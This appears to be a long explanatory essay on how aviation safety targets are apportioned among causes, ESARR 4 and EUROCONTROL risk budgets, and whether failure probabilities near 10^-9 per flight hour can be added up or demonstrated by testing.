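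Brooker (2002) assumes a million en-route flight hours a year over the United Kingdom and calculates, in *Airborne Separation Assurance Systems*, that the total target would mean one collision every 134 years. The radar share would mean one every 2,000 years.

Radar's 10% share is the weakest step. Earlier work had given radar a third of the horizontal target, and later work gave it 10% of a smaller target. A radar whose errors caused 2 × 10^-9 fatal accidents per hour would pass if its limit were a third of 1.0 × 10^-8 and fail if it were a tenth. One argument for the smaller fraction is that it leaves more of the budget for cases in which an aircraft is, in effect, in the "right place on wrong flight path". Brooker wanted comparatively large parts of the budget to go to these cases. An accurate radar does not prevent them, because it correctly shows an aircraft doing something it should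 not be doing.

Brooker also found that part of the budget had not been assigned. If radar error is allotted 10^-9, the other 9 × 10^-9 has to cover wrong clearances, wrong turns and every other cause of a horizontal collision. Unless somebody assigns that remainder, nobody has to show that these causes stay within it, so the radar can meet its limit even when the airspace as a whole exceeds its target. The vertical share has no such gap, because Harrison and Moek divided all of it in 1992 between "loss of planned separation" and "other" errors.

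He also objects to basing shares on past performance, because this tightens the limit for whoever does well. Suppose radar error causes four collisions in ten and controllers' mistakes cause six, and an authority divides its target 40:60 to match. The radar engineers then halve their errors. Radar error now causes two collisions for every six caused by controllers, so at the next review radar gets 25% of the target and controllers get 75%. The engineers face a tighter limit because they improved, while the controllers get a looser one without having changed anything.

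### Europe's limit for air traffic management

The collision target covers only one kind of accident. Controllers can also contribute to a collision on a runway or clear an aircraft to descend into a hill. EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), a safety rule usually called ESARR 4, therefore set one tolerable limit, 1.55 × 10^-8 per flight hour, for all accidents to which air traffic management (ATM) directly contributes.

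A contribution is direct if an ATM event was in the chain of causes and the accident would not have happened without it. The event need not be the main cause, so an accident still counts in full if a pilot's mistake was also necessary.

The ESARR 4 figure is easy to confuse with ICAO's 1.5 × 10^-8, but they cover different accidents. ICAO's figure is for fatal en-route collisions, whoever caused them. The ESARR 4 figure includes accidents on the ground and non-fatal accidents that seriously injure someone or badly damage the aircraft. It excludes any accident, even a mid-air collision, to which ATM did not directly contribute.

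The limit applies in addition to the airworthiness requirements for onboard equipment. EUROCONTROL gives the example of the radar transponder, which has to satisfy two budgets because it must not endanger the aircraft that carries it and must also work well enough for controllers to rely on it.

EUROCONTROL's guidance for national authorities, EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004), summarises the derivation. Analysts took the yearly number of accidents from 1988 to 1999 and estimated that ATM had directly contributed to 2% of them. They divided the result by the traffic forecast for 2015:

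limit = (accidents per year × 2%) ÷ flight hours expected in 2015.

If traffic grew as forecast and the system just met the limit, Europe would have as many of these accidents a year in 2015 as in the 1990s. The limit follows from the policy that the number of accidents must not rise with traffic. That policy is stricter than the JAA's rule for new aircraft, which held only the accident rate constant.

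ESARR 4 also states the limit as 2.31 × 10^-8 per flight. In *A different Historical Question*, a message to the same mailing list for safety engineers, Spriggs (2017) recalls that the figure per flight came first. By his account, somebody divided it by a conventional flight time of ninety minutes, which gives 1.54 × 10^-8 per flight hour, and rounded up. The arithmetic fits, but Spriggs says he has lost his references, and EUROCONTROL's summary allows for either flights or flight hours and doesn't mention ninety minutes.

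Spriggs was asking because someone had shown him a standard from outside commercial aviation that divided one published figure by the other to get an average flight time of 89.4 minutes. The standard treated a rounding error as a measurement. The 2% contribution is also a rounded estimate, so the third digit of 1.55 is not meaningful.

### Targets for each type of accident

ESARR 4 set a total but did not divide it. It warned that the figure was "not directly applicable to the classification of individual hazards" and that a method for dividing it might have to be developed. It also left the limits for serious incidents and lesser events blank until States had collected enough data.

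Engineers working on new navigation systems needed something more specific, and many could not tell which target applied to them. EUROCONTROL's draft method for navigation targets was an attempt to fill the gap. Its analysts sorted the 129 fatal accidents of large Western-built jets between 1990 and 2002 by type and by phase of flight. They set aside 64 in which ATM has little influence, such as fires and structural failures. The other 65 were

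- 34 flights into terrain with the aircraft under control,
- 20 landing accidents,
- 7 aircraft involved in runway collisions,
- 3 aircraft involved in mid-air collisions, and
- 1 accident caused by another aircraft's wake.

These numbers are very small when spread over seven phases of flight, so the analysts had to fill the gaps with other evidence. For taxiway collisions, they used a risk model, which estimated the equivalent of 0.7 of an aircraft in thirteen years.

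The analysts then adjusted for the downward trend in accidents. For mid-air collisions they used a fall of about 4.5% a year, because accidents of all types together and reported near misses in British airspace had both fallen at about that rate. For flights into terrain they used 8% a year, although that trend was not statistically significant. After the further cut to offset traffic growth, they had a 2015 target for each type of accident that covered all causes.

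To compare these targets with ESARR 4, the analysts had to include non-fatal accidents and then keep only ATM's direct contribution.

| Type of accident | Target for fatal accidents, per flight | All accidents for each fatal one | ATM's direct contribution | ATM's share, per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiway collision | 1.9 × 10^-9 | 97.1 | 10% | 2 × 10^-8 |
| Landing accident | 5.3 × 10^-8 | 11.9 | 1% | 6 × 10^-9 |
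| Runway collision | 1.9 × 10^-8 | 1.3 | 18.1% | 4 × 10^-9 |
| Mid-air collision | 5.5 × 10^-9 | 1.0 | 72% | 4 × 10^-9 |
| Flight into terrain | 3.3 × 10^-8 | 1.3 | 4.3% | 2 × 10^-9 |
| Wake accident | 1.8 × 10^-9 | 9.1 | 6.9% | 1 × 10^-9 |
| Sum | | | | 3.7 × 10^-8 |

Dividing the sum by a flight of 1.5 hours gives the 2.5 × 10^-8 per flight hour that came out above the existing limit.

More than half of ATM's budget goes to taxiway collisions, although none of those jets had a fatal one during the period. This is because there are about 97 taxiway accidents for each fatal one, and the budget counts every accident equally, whether it damages a wing or destroys two airliners. Mid-air collisions, which controllers mainly exist to prevent, get about a tenth of the budget, though the shares would be very different if the budget counted deaths.

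The shares also depend on figures that nobody had measured well. The 1% for landing accidents is an assumption. For taxiing, an air traffic provider estimated ATM's direct contribution at 60%, rather than the 10% used in the table. Using 60% would raise the taxiway share to 1.1 × 10^-7 per flight, three times the original sum of all six shares. The provider studied only accidents already related to ATM, which probably explains much of the gap, and EUROCONTROL later warned against applying such figures in a different context.

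The method also tightens every target by the same percentage, which EUROCONTROL's draft calls "very unlikely to be the optimal approach". For example, equipping more runways for precision approaches might save more lives than making those approaches even safer, but a uniform cut gives nobody a reason to equip more runways.

### Division among States

An aircraft is exposed to radar errors and wrong clearances in the same hour, so the rates for different causes add up. Each hour of flight takes place in one State's airspace, so Europe's rate is the average of the national rates, weighted by traffic, rather than their sum. If every State keeps within 1.55 × 10^-8 accidents per flight hour, Europe does too, and a State with a tenth of the traffic has a tenth of the permitted accidents.

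The 2004 guidance gave each State the option of calculating its own limit. The State would divide the number of its accidents per year that had a direct ATM contribution by the flight hours it expected in 2015. If the result was above the European limit, the European limit applied, and if it was below, the State could choose either figure.

This works badly for small States. A State with 300,000 flight hours a year and no growth would average one such accident every 215 years at the European limit. If it had one between 1988 and 1999, its calculated rate would be 2.8 × 10^-7, eighteen times the limit, which would not help it judge its controllers.

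Countries with no recorded accidents could adopt the European figure. But EUROCONTROL notes that some countries read the policy as forbidding any increase in their own accidents, so they could not use the European figure if their national one was lower. A country with some recorded accidents could therefore have a stricter limit than a country with none.

The European Union adopted the rest of ESARR 4 into law without the target of 1.55 × 10^-8, because it considered quantified targets not yet mature enough. In 2006 EUROCONTROL agreed to develop them at the European Commission's request. EUROCONTROL's *Draft Advisory Material for the Establishment of a Risk Classification Scheme* (2008) proposed a common target of 10^-8 accidents per flight hour for the design of the system in 2020. This target was stricter because the number was lower and because it also covered accidents to which ATM contributed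 only indirectly.

The derivation of the target is hard to follow. According to the draft, it assumes a threefold improvement on the median rate for 2001 to 2006, given as 1.16 × 10^-7, which would produce about 4 × 10^-8. Only the tenfold improvement that the Commission had called for would bring that rate close to 10^-8. However, the yearly rates listed in the same document have a median of about 3.2 × 10^-7, and even a tenfold improvement on that would give about 3.2 × 10^-8. The target looks more like a political ambition rounded to a power of ten than the result of a calculation.

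Each State was then to divide the target, at least among its organisations or by its traffic. EUROCONTROL did not prescribe a split, because "a single valid apportionment of ATM does not exist". Hazards differ between units, so a centre that handles only cruising aircraft has no role in preventing taxiway collisions, and an airport tower has little to do with errors at 35,000 feet. A State could divide the target by function, phase of flight, type of hazard or type of accident. Dividing by type of accident is unambiguous, but a designer can't work out from it what to build.

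According to the draft, designers should be able to rely on the shares and meet them in practice, and each share should be traceable to the total. The shares should not change much when an assumption does, or depend on past data that do not fit local conditions. The draft's example is a small regional airport where a low-cost airline is about to start flying. The airport's record comes from a few quiet years, so it is a poor guide to the risk once traffic has grown. If a share proved unachievable, the State could relax it, but would have to make up the difference elsewhere.

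The proposal does not seem to have become a rule. In 2024 *Quantitative Safety Levels* still listed the material as a draft and gave 1.55 × 10^-8 as Europe's overall target, although Spriggs had described ESARR 4 in 2017 as long obsolete in the EU. Service providers have instead done much of the work of setting criteria. EUROCONTROL's *Acceptable Means of Compliance with ESSAR 4* includes assessments of the Dutch and German providers' own criteria as ways of meeting the rule. EASA has since proposed guidance on how providers should determine safety criteria when they change their systems.

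Letting each provider set its own criteria leaves the decision to the people who know the equipment and procedures best. But a provider sees only its own part of the system, and it benefits from a larger share of the allowed risk. If a State accepts each provider's criteria separately, someone must still compare them with a total.

### The case for consistent targets

By 2015, European aviation had several inconsistent targets. For collisions in cruise, EUROCONTROL's navigation method gave a target of 1.6 × 10^-9 fatal accidents per hour, about a ninth of ICAO's 1.5 × 10^-8, so whether a design passed could depend on which document the engineer followed.

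Brooker's *Consistent and up-to-date aviation safety targets* (2004) argues that such inconsistency wastes safety effort. If one target is far stricter than another for no good reason, money goes to a hazard that is already small instead of to one where it would prevent more deaths. Many targets were decades old, had not kept pace with improvements in safety, and were not set for any particular future year. Brooker thought that a consistent set was feasible, but that some targets would have to become considerably stricter.

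He added a caveat about "loosely coupled" systems, whose parts depend on one another only weakly, so that a fault in one need not spread quickly to the rest. He thought the approach of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, might suit these systems better than a target level of safety. The Executive treats some risks as intolerable whatever the benefit. Below that level, it expects whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. This approach requires an upper limit on risk, but the limit does not have to be divided among causes or organisations. Its drawback is that many organisations can each do everything reasonable and still create more risk together than society wants to accept.

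ESARR 4 combined the two approaches by requiring providers to improve safety further "whenever reasonable", even if they had met the numerical limit.

### Grounds for choosing the shares

Authorities can divide the target equally, or they can base each party's share on its past record, its ability to improve, or the cost of improving. In an invented example that shows how much the choice matters, three causes of collision have a combined rate of 20 × 10^-9 per flight hour, and the authority wants to reduce it to 10 × 10^-9.

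| Cause | Present rate | Lowest achievable rate | Cost of removing one unit, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar error | 2 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Controllers' mistakes | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Pilots' mistakes | 12 | 5 | 2 |

Every row below adds up to the required 10.

| Ground for the split | Radar | Controllers | Pilots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | Impossible for pilots |
| Past record | 1 | 3 | 6 | Impossible for radar |
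| Ability to improve | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.9 | Achievable for €20 million |
| Lowest cost | 2 | 2 | 6 | Achievable for €16 million |

Equal shares need no data and leave little to argue about, which helps explain why regulators used them for failure conditions and for the three directions. But they depend on how someone draws up the list of causes. If the authority counts pilots' wrong turns and wrong speeds as two causes, there are four shares of 2.5, pilots get two of them, and the equal split becomes achievable even though none of the risks has changed.

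Dividing the target in proportion to past accidents at least reflects where accidents come from, and an authority can often look up the record. But this method requires the same percentage cut from everyone, including those with little left to cut. It fails in the example because radar is already close to the best that engineers can do. It also creates the perverse incentive that Brooker described, and it provides no way to set a limit for a cause that has had no accidents.

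Dividing the target by ability to improve avoids impossible demands, because each cause is reduced by the same fraction, here 87%, of its achievable reduction. But the authority has to know what is achievable, and the organisations it is about to limit usually have the best evidence. An organisation that underestimates its own ability to improve gets a larger share of the target.

The cheapest split requires no improvement to radar and gets the whole reduction from the two kinds of human error. The €4 million saved could buy more safety. But if the radar supplier, the controllers' employer and the airlines are separate organisations, the employer and the airlines pay for the whole improvement. They could reasonably ask the supplier to contribute, and they have as much reason as the supplier to exaggerate their costs.

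## Whether the shares add up to the total

A limit of 10^-9 per flight hour on each catastrophic failure condition keeps an airliner's systems within 10^-7 accidents per flight hour only if the aircraft has no more than a hundred such conditions, the maker has listed them all, and the calculated probabilities are right. Even then, 10^-7 is a rate, so the number of accidents within the limit depends on how many hours airliners fly.

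### How many conditions an airliner has

An aircraft maker could count its own catastrophic conditions, because the functional hazard assessment lists them. But neither the JAA's guidance nor the FAA's gives a count for any real aircraft, and the FAA calls the hundred conditions "theoretical". Engineers sometimes explain the hundred as ten systems with ten conditions each, but both of those numbers are also round guesses.

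The count also depends on how finely the maker divides its list. The definition of a failure condition in the FAA's 2022 proposal takes account of the phase of flight, adverse operating conditions and external events. A maker might therefore list a total loss of braking once, or separately for landing and for an abandoned take-off. Listing it twice would give the same aircraft two allowances of 10^-9 instead of one.

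The total for systems varies as follows if every condition is at its limit, or at three times its limit, a value the FAA normally accepts.

| Catastrophic conditions | Each at 10^-9 per hour | Each at 3 × 10^-9 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^-7 | 3 × 10^-7 |
| 300 | 3 × 10^-7 | 9 × 10^-7 |

The highest of these totals is almost the whole accident rate of 10^-6 from which the JAA started.

These totals are upper bounds, because many conditions on a real aircraft will be well below the limit. If 30 conditions were at 10^-9 and another 270 were at 10^-10, the total would be 5.7 × 10^-8, which is within 10^-7. An aircraft with 300 conditions can therefore be safer than one with 100 conditions all at the limit.

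Some calculation methods also overstate the probabilities. The FAA (2006) asked a group of manufacturers and regulators, the Airplane-Level Safety Analysis Working Group, to make safety assessments more consistent. The group's 2010 report describes analysts who assume that a latent failure has been present for the whole interval between checks, which doubles its average probability. Others treat an electronic unit as a single part in the fault tree, as if all its ways of failing happened at once, which can overstate a failure rate by several orders of magnitude. Adding up such figures would give too high a total, provided nothing is missing.

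### Hazards outside the sum

The FAA deliberately exempts burst engine rotors, ruptured engine cases, propeller debris and certain single brake failures from the 10^-9 limit and covers them with other rules. The brake rule limits the effect of a failure instead of its probability. A single failure may at most double the aircraft's stopping distance. The FAA considers the circumstances of brake failures too varied to determine how often they would occur or how they would end.

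In 2024 the FAA also exempted jammed flight controls from its probability limits, because calculating the probability of a jam is impractical. EASA exempts them only from the rule against single failures, so the American and European budgets for the same aircraft cover slightly different hazards. The exempted risk could use up a whole share. The rules allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that further failures will prevent a safe landing after a jam, and multiplying this by EASA's rate for jams gives 10^-9 to 10^-10 per hour.

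Regulators have good reason to handle these hazards separately, since an invented probability would not make anyone safer. But the budget then leaves out hazards whose probability is hard to calculate, whether or not they are rare.

The certification calculation also leaves out manufacturing defects and faulty parts that slip through inspection, because it describes an aircraft built as designed. The working group excluded these from its own study because other methods deal with them. It also excluded the airframe structure and flight outside the design conditions, such as through volcanic ash.

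Airlines may also fly an aircraft when equipment on an approved list is known to be out of order. The group acknowledged in its report that the risk on such a flight may be higher than the average calculated for a fully working aircraft. Suppose a condition has a probability of 10^-9 per hour on a fully working aircraft and 10^-7 with one permitted item out of order. If the fleet flies 2% of its hours that way, the true average is about 3 × 10^-9. The group recommended a standard calculation to keep these flights from pushing the fleet's average over its limit. It also wanted manufacturers to document when parts must be replaced, because a part that wears out fails more often as it ages.

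The calculation's largest omission is the probability of mistakes by pilots or mechanics. In 2006 the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, expressed concern about safety assessments that omitted certain structural failures and failures in how people and systems interact. An accident in which the crew mishandles a minor fault may therefore not be counted in any share.

Finally, a maker can miss a hazard. According to the FAA, aircraft systems are much more integrated than in 1970, and the separate rules that covered different systems then could leave a hazard uncovered. The 2024 rule applies more consistent criteria to reduce that danger. But nobody has designed against a missed hazard, so there is no reason to expect its probability to be near 10^-9. Regulators did not adopt the explicit reserve that Lundberg proposed for such cases.

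### Dependence between conditions and within them

The summation rule still holds when two failure conditions are dependent. If a fire can cause both a loss of hydraulic power and a loss of electrical power, the sum counts that fire twice and is too high. However, each condition's probability must include the chance that a fire causes it. If analysts leave fires out of both probabilities, those inputs are wrong and the sum is too low.

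Dependence between failures can cause much larger errors within a single failure condition. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, note that assuming independence generally makes the calculated probability too low at an "and" gate in a fault tree, where several failures must happen together, and too high at an "or" gate, where any one is enough. Most of an aircraft's safety depends on redundancy, which fault trees represent with "and" gates, so wrongly assuming independence can make the aircraft look safer than it is.

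The general formula for two failures, A and B, is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

In a 2022 review, the National Academies observe that dependence usually raises the second factor. Suppose the analyst uses 10^-4 for it, but a weakness common to both parts makes it 10^-2. The condition is then a hundred times more likely than the calculation shows. If an aircraft has a hundred conditions, each with a calculated probability of 10^-9, a few such errors have a large effect on the total:

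| Conditions with this error | True total per flight hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^-7 |
| 1 | 2 × 10^-7 |
| 5 | 6 × 10^-7 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^-6 |

A single error doubles the total, as much as a hundred extra conditions at the limit would. Ten errors raise it above the accident rate the JAA started from. Making the other conditions less likely offers little protection, because the condition with the faulty figure would use up the whole 10^-7 even if the other ninety-nine could never happen.

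A single mistake may also affect many estimates. The same electrical supply can appear in dozens of fault trees, and if analysts misjudge how it fails, they will underestimate the probability of every condition that depends on it. Errors in the worst few calculations therefore matter more than whether an airliner has 100 or 150 catastrophic conditions.

### More flying permits more accidents

For the large Western-built jets of the 1990s, a total of 10^-7 per flight hour allowed about three system-caused accidents a year. ICAO counted 38 million flights in 2025, or about 68 million hours if the average flight lasts 1.8 hours, as it did for those jets. Over that many hours, the same total allows about seven accidents a year, and three hundred conditions at 3 × 10^-9 each would allow about 62. The comparison with the 1990s is rough because ICAO's count covers a wider range of aircraft.

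To hold the number at three a year, regulators would have to cut the total to about 4 × 10^-8 and each of a hundred shares to 4 × 10^-10. If flying doubled again, they would have to halve both.

Whether an hourly limit should tighten as traffic grows depends on whom it protects. A constant rate treats passengers in 1990 and 2025 equally, because a passenger's risk in each hour aboard doesn't depend on how many other people are flying. With more flights at that rate, though, the public sees crashes more often. European policy for air traffic management aimed to stop the number of accidents from rising, but the certification limit is not adjusted for traffic growth.

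Over the life of an aircraft type, catastrophic accidents can also become likely even if each condition that could cause one is "extremely improbable". In the earlier example of a type that flew 60 million hours, a condition with a probability of 10^-9 per flight hour had about a 6% chance of ever occurring. With a hundred such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes is six, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 400.

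In 2001 the FAA also used a broader definition of an extremely improbable condition, as one not anticipated on any transport aeroplane rather than on any aircraft of one type. If every airliner in the world had the same condition with a probability of 10^-9 per flight hour, it would occur about once every 15 years at today's traffic, so the broader definition would require a stricter limit.

### Whether anyone checks the sum

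British regulators introduced equal shares so that nobody would have to add up the probabilities of the failure conditions, and American guidance keeps this approach. The FAA's circular has safety objectives for catastrophic conditions that cover single failures, latent failures and the probability of each condition, but not the total probability for the aircraft.

The FAA asked the Airplane-Level Safety Analysis Working Group to define specific risk, review how existing rules handled it, and recommend changes. It did not ask the group to count catastrophic conditions or add up their probabilities. The group used "airplane-level" to mean consistency across systems, and it compared the risk on a particular flight with the limit for one condition.

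Its members were also wary of making that limit stricter in practice. In their notes on latent failures, they recommended that new criteria should not force combinations of failures from 10^-9 down to 10^-12. That advice is reasonable if 10^-9 is already safe enough for each condition, but it would rule out the stricter shares that an aircraft with several hundred conditions might need.

One participant objected that colleagues were treating an average of 10^-9 per hour as the standard. This participant thought the real standard was that nobody should expect the condition to occur, and that the number was "simply an indicator we use to filter out clearly inadequate designs".

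Manufacturers and foreign regulators had another chance to bring up the total when they commented on the 2022 proposal. Their comments on the general requirement for aircraft systems mostly concerned latent failures, maintenance tasks and differences from European wording. The FAA's account of those comments includes no request for a limit on the whole aircraft. It doesn't cover comments on the draft circular, which the agency answered separately.

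The FAA denies that its probability values are accident-rate goals and keeps them because service experience has been acceptable. This is a coherent defence of 10^-9 as a screening test, but it gives up the original reason for choosing that number, which was that 10^-9 for each condition would achieve 10^-7 for the aircraft. If the total is not a goal, deriving 10^-9 from it no longer shows that 10^-9 is strict enough.

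Checking the sum is also more practical than it used to be. It was onerous for Concorde because somebody first had to analyse every hazard. Makers now have to assess each catastrophic condition anyway, and they calculate a probability for most complex systems, so adding the results would take little extra work. The sum would omit simple systems that engineers assess by judgement, and it would not reveal missing hazards or hidden dependence between them. But it would show regulators how many catastrophic conditions a new design has and how close they are to their limits.

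Once an aircraft is in service, the FAA also estimates risk with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) says the agency uses the results to guide corrective action for an unsafe condition. The method sets no threshold for grounding an aircraft, and the review says it should not. The review also recommends updating the method's handbook with current accident rates. The method helps the FAA respond to a known problem, which is different from checking whether all the shares still fit within a total.

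In 2006 the NTSB called for a programme to keep assessing safety-critical systems throughout an aircraft's life. Vincent writes in an article for the International Federation of Airworthiness that manufacturers can now collect large amounts of live operating data and use it to re-examine their assumptions. With such data, they could correct the estimated failure rates of parts and check how often crews respond as the analysis assumed, without waiting for an accident to reveal an error.

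### The accident record

The accident record is a better test of the total than of any single share, because catastrophic conditions of every kind contribute to the total. The table compares the record of large Western-built jets from 1990 to 2002 with the number of system-caused accidents expected under each assumption.

| Assumption | Accidents in 378.5 million hours |
|---|---|
| 100 conditions at 10^-9 | 38 |
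| 300 conditions at 10^-9 | 114 |
| 300 conditions at 3 × 10^-9 | 341 |
| Systems caused 10% of the actual fatal accidents | 13 |
| Actual fatal accidents from all causes | 129 |

The jets cannot have had three hundred catastrophic conditions, each at 3 × 10^-9, because systems alone would then have caused far more fatal accidents than happened. Even three hundred conditions, each at 10^-9, would have left only about 15 accidents for all other causes combined, which is hard to believe when 34 accidents were controlled flights into terrain. Either these aircraft had far fewer than three hundred catastrophic conditions, or most of the conditions occurred at rates well below the limit.

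If systems still caused 10% of fatal accidents, as the JAA estimated, they caused about 3.4 × 10^-8 fatal accidents per hour, or about a third of the total allowed for systems. They could have caused up to 29% of fatal accidents without exceeding that total. The 10% estimate is old, though, and how to classify an accident is often debatable. For example, the worn screw mechanism on Alaska Airlines Flight 261 could count as a system failure or, because it lacked lubrication, as a maintenance error.

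In 2024 and 2025, ICAO counted an average of seven fatal accidents a year from all causes, about as many as a rate of 10^-7 per hour would allow from system failures alone. The world fleet would therefore be near or within the systems total even if system failures had caused every fatal accident.

The average accident rate can be low even if one aircraft type has a high rate. Suppose one type flies 1% of the world's hours and its systems cause accidents at 10^-6 per hour, which exposes its passengers to ten times the intended total risk. That type would add only 10^-8 per hour to the world rate, or about two accidents every three years, so the world figures would barely change.

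The record is also weak evidence of whether the individual calculations were right. In the earlier example, one condition in a hundred was a hundred times more likely than calculated. That condition would cause about half of the aircraft's system accidents, so investigators would often find a mistaken assumption behind a crash even if nearly all the analysis was sound.

The Lauda Air crash of 1991 shows how such an accident can change later designs. According to the FAA, the Boeing 767 took off with an undetected contaminated valve in its thrust reverser system. A short circuit and that fault together deployed the reverser in flight, and 223 people died. The low accident rate of recent years is therefore partly due to corrections made after earlier crashes, such as the third lock on reversers, as well as to the probabilities that makers calculated before their aircraft carried passengers.

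## Whether probabilities this small can be demonstrated

Testing alone cannot confirm a limit of 10^-9 per flight hour before an aircraft enters service. To show with 95% confidence that a failure condition is rarer than that, a manufacturer would have to run the system for about 3 × 10^9 hours without seeing the failure, which would take one unit about 340,000 years. Collisions are also too rare for airspace planners to measure the risk directly, but planners can count aircraft flying at the wrong height and use that to estimate it. A manufacturer has to rely on calculation, experience with older designs, or rules that don't depend on a probability.

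### The arithmetic of testing

If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−t × 10^-9) = 0.05, which gives t ≈ 3 × 10^9 hours.

Demonstrating a failure rate with 95% confidence requires a test time of about three divided by the rate, if no failures occur. For a rate of 10^-9 per hour, that is about 3 × 10^9 hours, and a single failure during the test raises it to about 4.7 × 10^9 hours.

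| Hours observed | Hours per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| One unit running continuously | 8,760 | 340,000 |
| 1,000 units running continuously | 8.8 million | 340 |
| 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year | 3 million | 1,000 |
| All commercial flights at the 2025 level | About 68 million | 44 |

The last row would help only if every airliner had the same system. If one aircraft type flies 60 million hours over its whole life without a particular failure, that record establishes, at 95% confidence, only that the failure is rarer than 5 × 10^-8 per hour, a bound fifty times the limit.

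In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, someone with no prior opinion of the program should put its chance of surviving another t hours at t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours and about a 1% chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would have to run for 10^9 hours without failure to have an even chance of surviving another 10^9.

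A tester who already trusts the program needs less evidence, but then most of the confidence comes from that trust. In one of their examples, the tester wants to show that a program has an even chance of running for 10^6 hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. The tester essentially has to believe the program is that reliable before testing starts.

### Why software is harder

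Software fails because of design mistakes, not wear. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli model these failures as a fixed chance of failure for each input. They use a goal of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, ten times stricter than the FAA's hourly limit. A flight control program that reads ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them on such a flight, so its chance of failure on each input can be no more than 2.8 × 10^-15.

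Programmers normally correct a program as they test it, and statistical models can use the improvement so far to predict its reliability after the next correction. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. Even if each program's trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the goal would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

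Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Testing it twelve times as long made its average time between failures less than four times longer. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, and those that remain may be extremely rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so a good record from before the correction may no longer apply.

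Faster testing only partly solves the problem. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, could be checked against their goal in about 16 months, but flight controls need many inputs every second. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. However, the simulator may be inaccurate, and so may the method used to check each answer. If that method cannot recognise a certain dangerous error, running more tests won't reveal it.

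A good development record does little to show that a failure probability is this small. By the reasoning of the 1993 paper, a company whose method has succeeded on ten similar programs has an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next. A mathematical proof can cover every input, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

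Both pairs of researchers argue that nobody can establish beforehand that flight software fails no more than once in 10^9 hours. Neither pair showed that it fails more often than that. Littlewood and Strigini also say that the limit of what can be shown varies with the system and the evidence, so they reject the fixed limit, such as 10^-4, that others have attributed to them.

### What multiplication assumes

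Calculations for hardware seem to avoid the problem because engineers can test the parts instead of the whole system. In the earlier example of a flight control system with two channels, each channel could fail no more than once in 100,000 hours. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 channels running at once would complete in about four months. Engineers then multiply the two channels' failure rates to estimate the system's failure rate, which is too low to measure directly.

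But the multiplication assumes that the channels fail independently, which is as hard to test as the whole system. In the example, events that disable both channels must make up no more than 1 in 10,000 channel failures. To show that with 95% confidence, engineers would have to examine about 30,000 channel failures and find no such event. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that would take 3 × 10^9 hours of operation, as long as testing the whole system directly.

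Butler and Finelli accept that independence is a reasonable assumption for hardware failures in parts with separate housings and power supplies, though nobody can prove it. Programs are different because their faults come from human reasoning. Suppose three teams each write a version of the same program, and the aircraft uses the majority answer. Each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the versions failed independently, the majority would be wrong about 10^-8 times per hour. If they always failed on the same inputs, the rate would be 3.6 × 10^-3 per hour, over 300,000 times higher.

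Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every team. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 1 in 10,000, even if the teams never spoke to each other.

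Even a long test may not reveal that software versions fail together more often than independence implies. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail 10^-5 times per hour. If the versions failed independently, the system would fail about 3 × 10^-10 times per hour. If they actually failed together 10^-7 times per hour, a test lasting a hundred years would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

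The calculation also needs a complete list of faults, and testing each part separately cannot reveal a mistake in how the designer combined the parts. Littlewood and Strigini point out that conventional hardware calculations leave out design faults too, so rebuilding a complex function without software would not solve the problem.

### Downer's explanation

If neither tests nor calculations can establish such small probabilities, the low accident rate of airliners needs another explanation. John Downer, who studies technology and its regulation, offers one in *Rational Accidents* (2024) and the article *The Aviation Paradox* (2017). He argues that regulators predict a new airliner's reliability mainly from its predecessors' service record, although they present the prediction as a product of tests and models.

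Downer doubts that anyone can be sure tests resemble real flying in every way that matters. To check whether an engine can survive a bird strike, engineers fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, and they still argue about the species, the number and the speed. Small differences between test and reality are harmless for most products, but they matter for aircraft, which must be much more reliable. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer explains that each tenfold gain in reliability requires engineers to anticipate events ten times more obscure.

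In his account, manufacturers overcame this limit by changing their designs slowly and investigating failures thoroughly. Long service exposed problems that no test had found, and the lessons applied to the next aircraft because it was similar. For example, after two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress concentrated at the corners of the windows, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed. Manufacturers also waited decades after military aircraft adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials before using them in airliners, even though they could have saved fuel.

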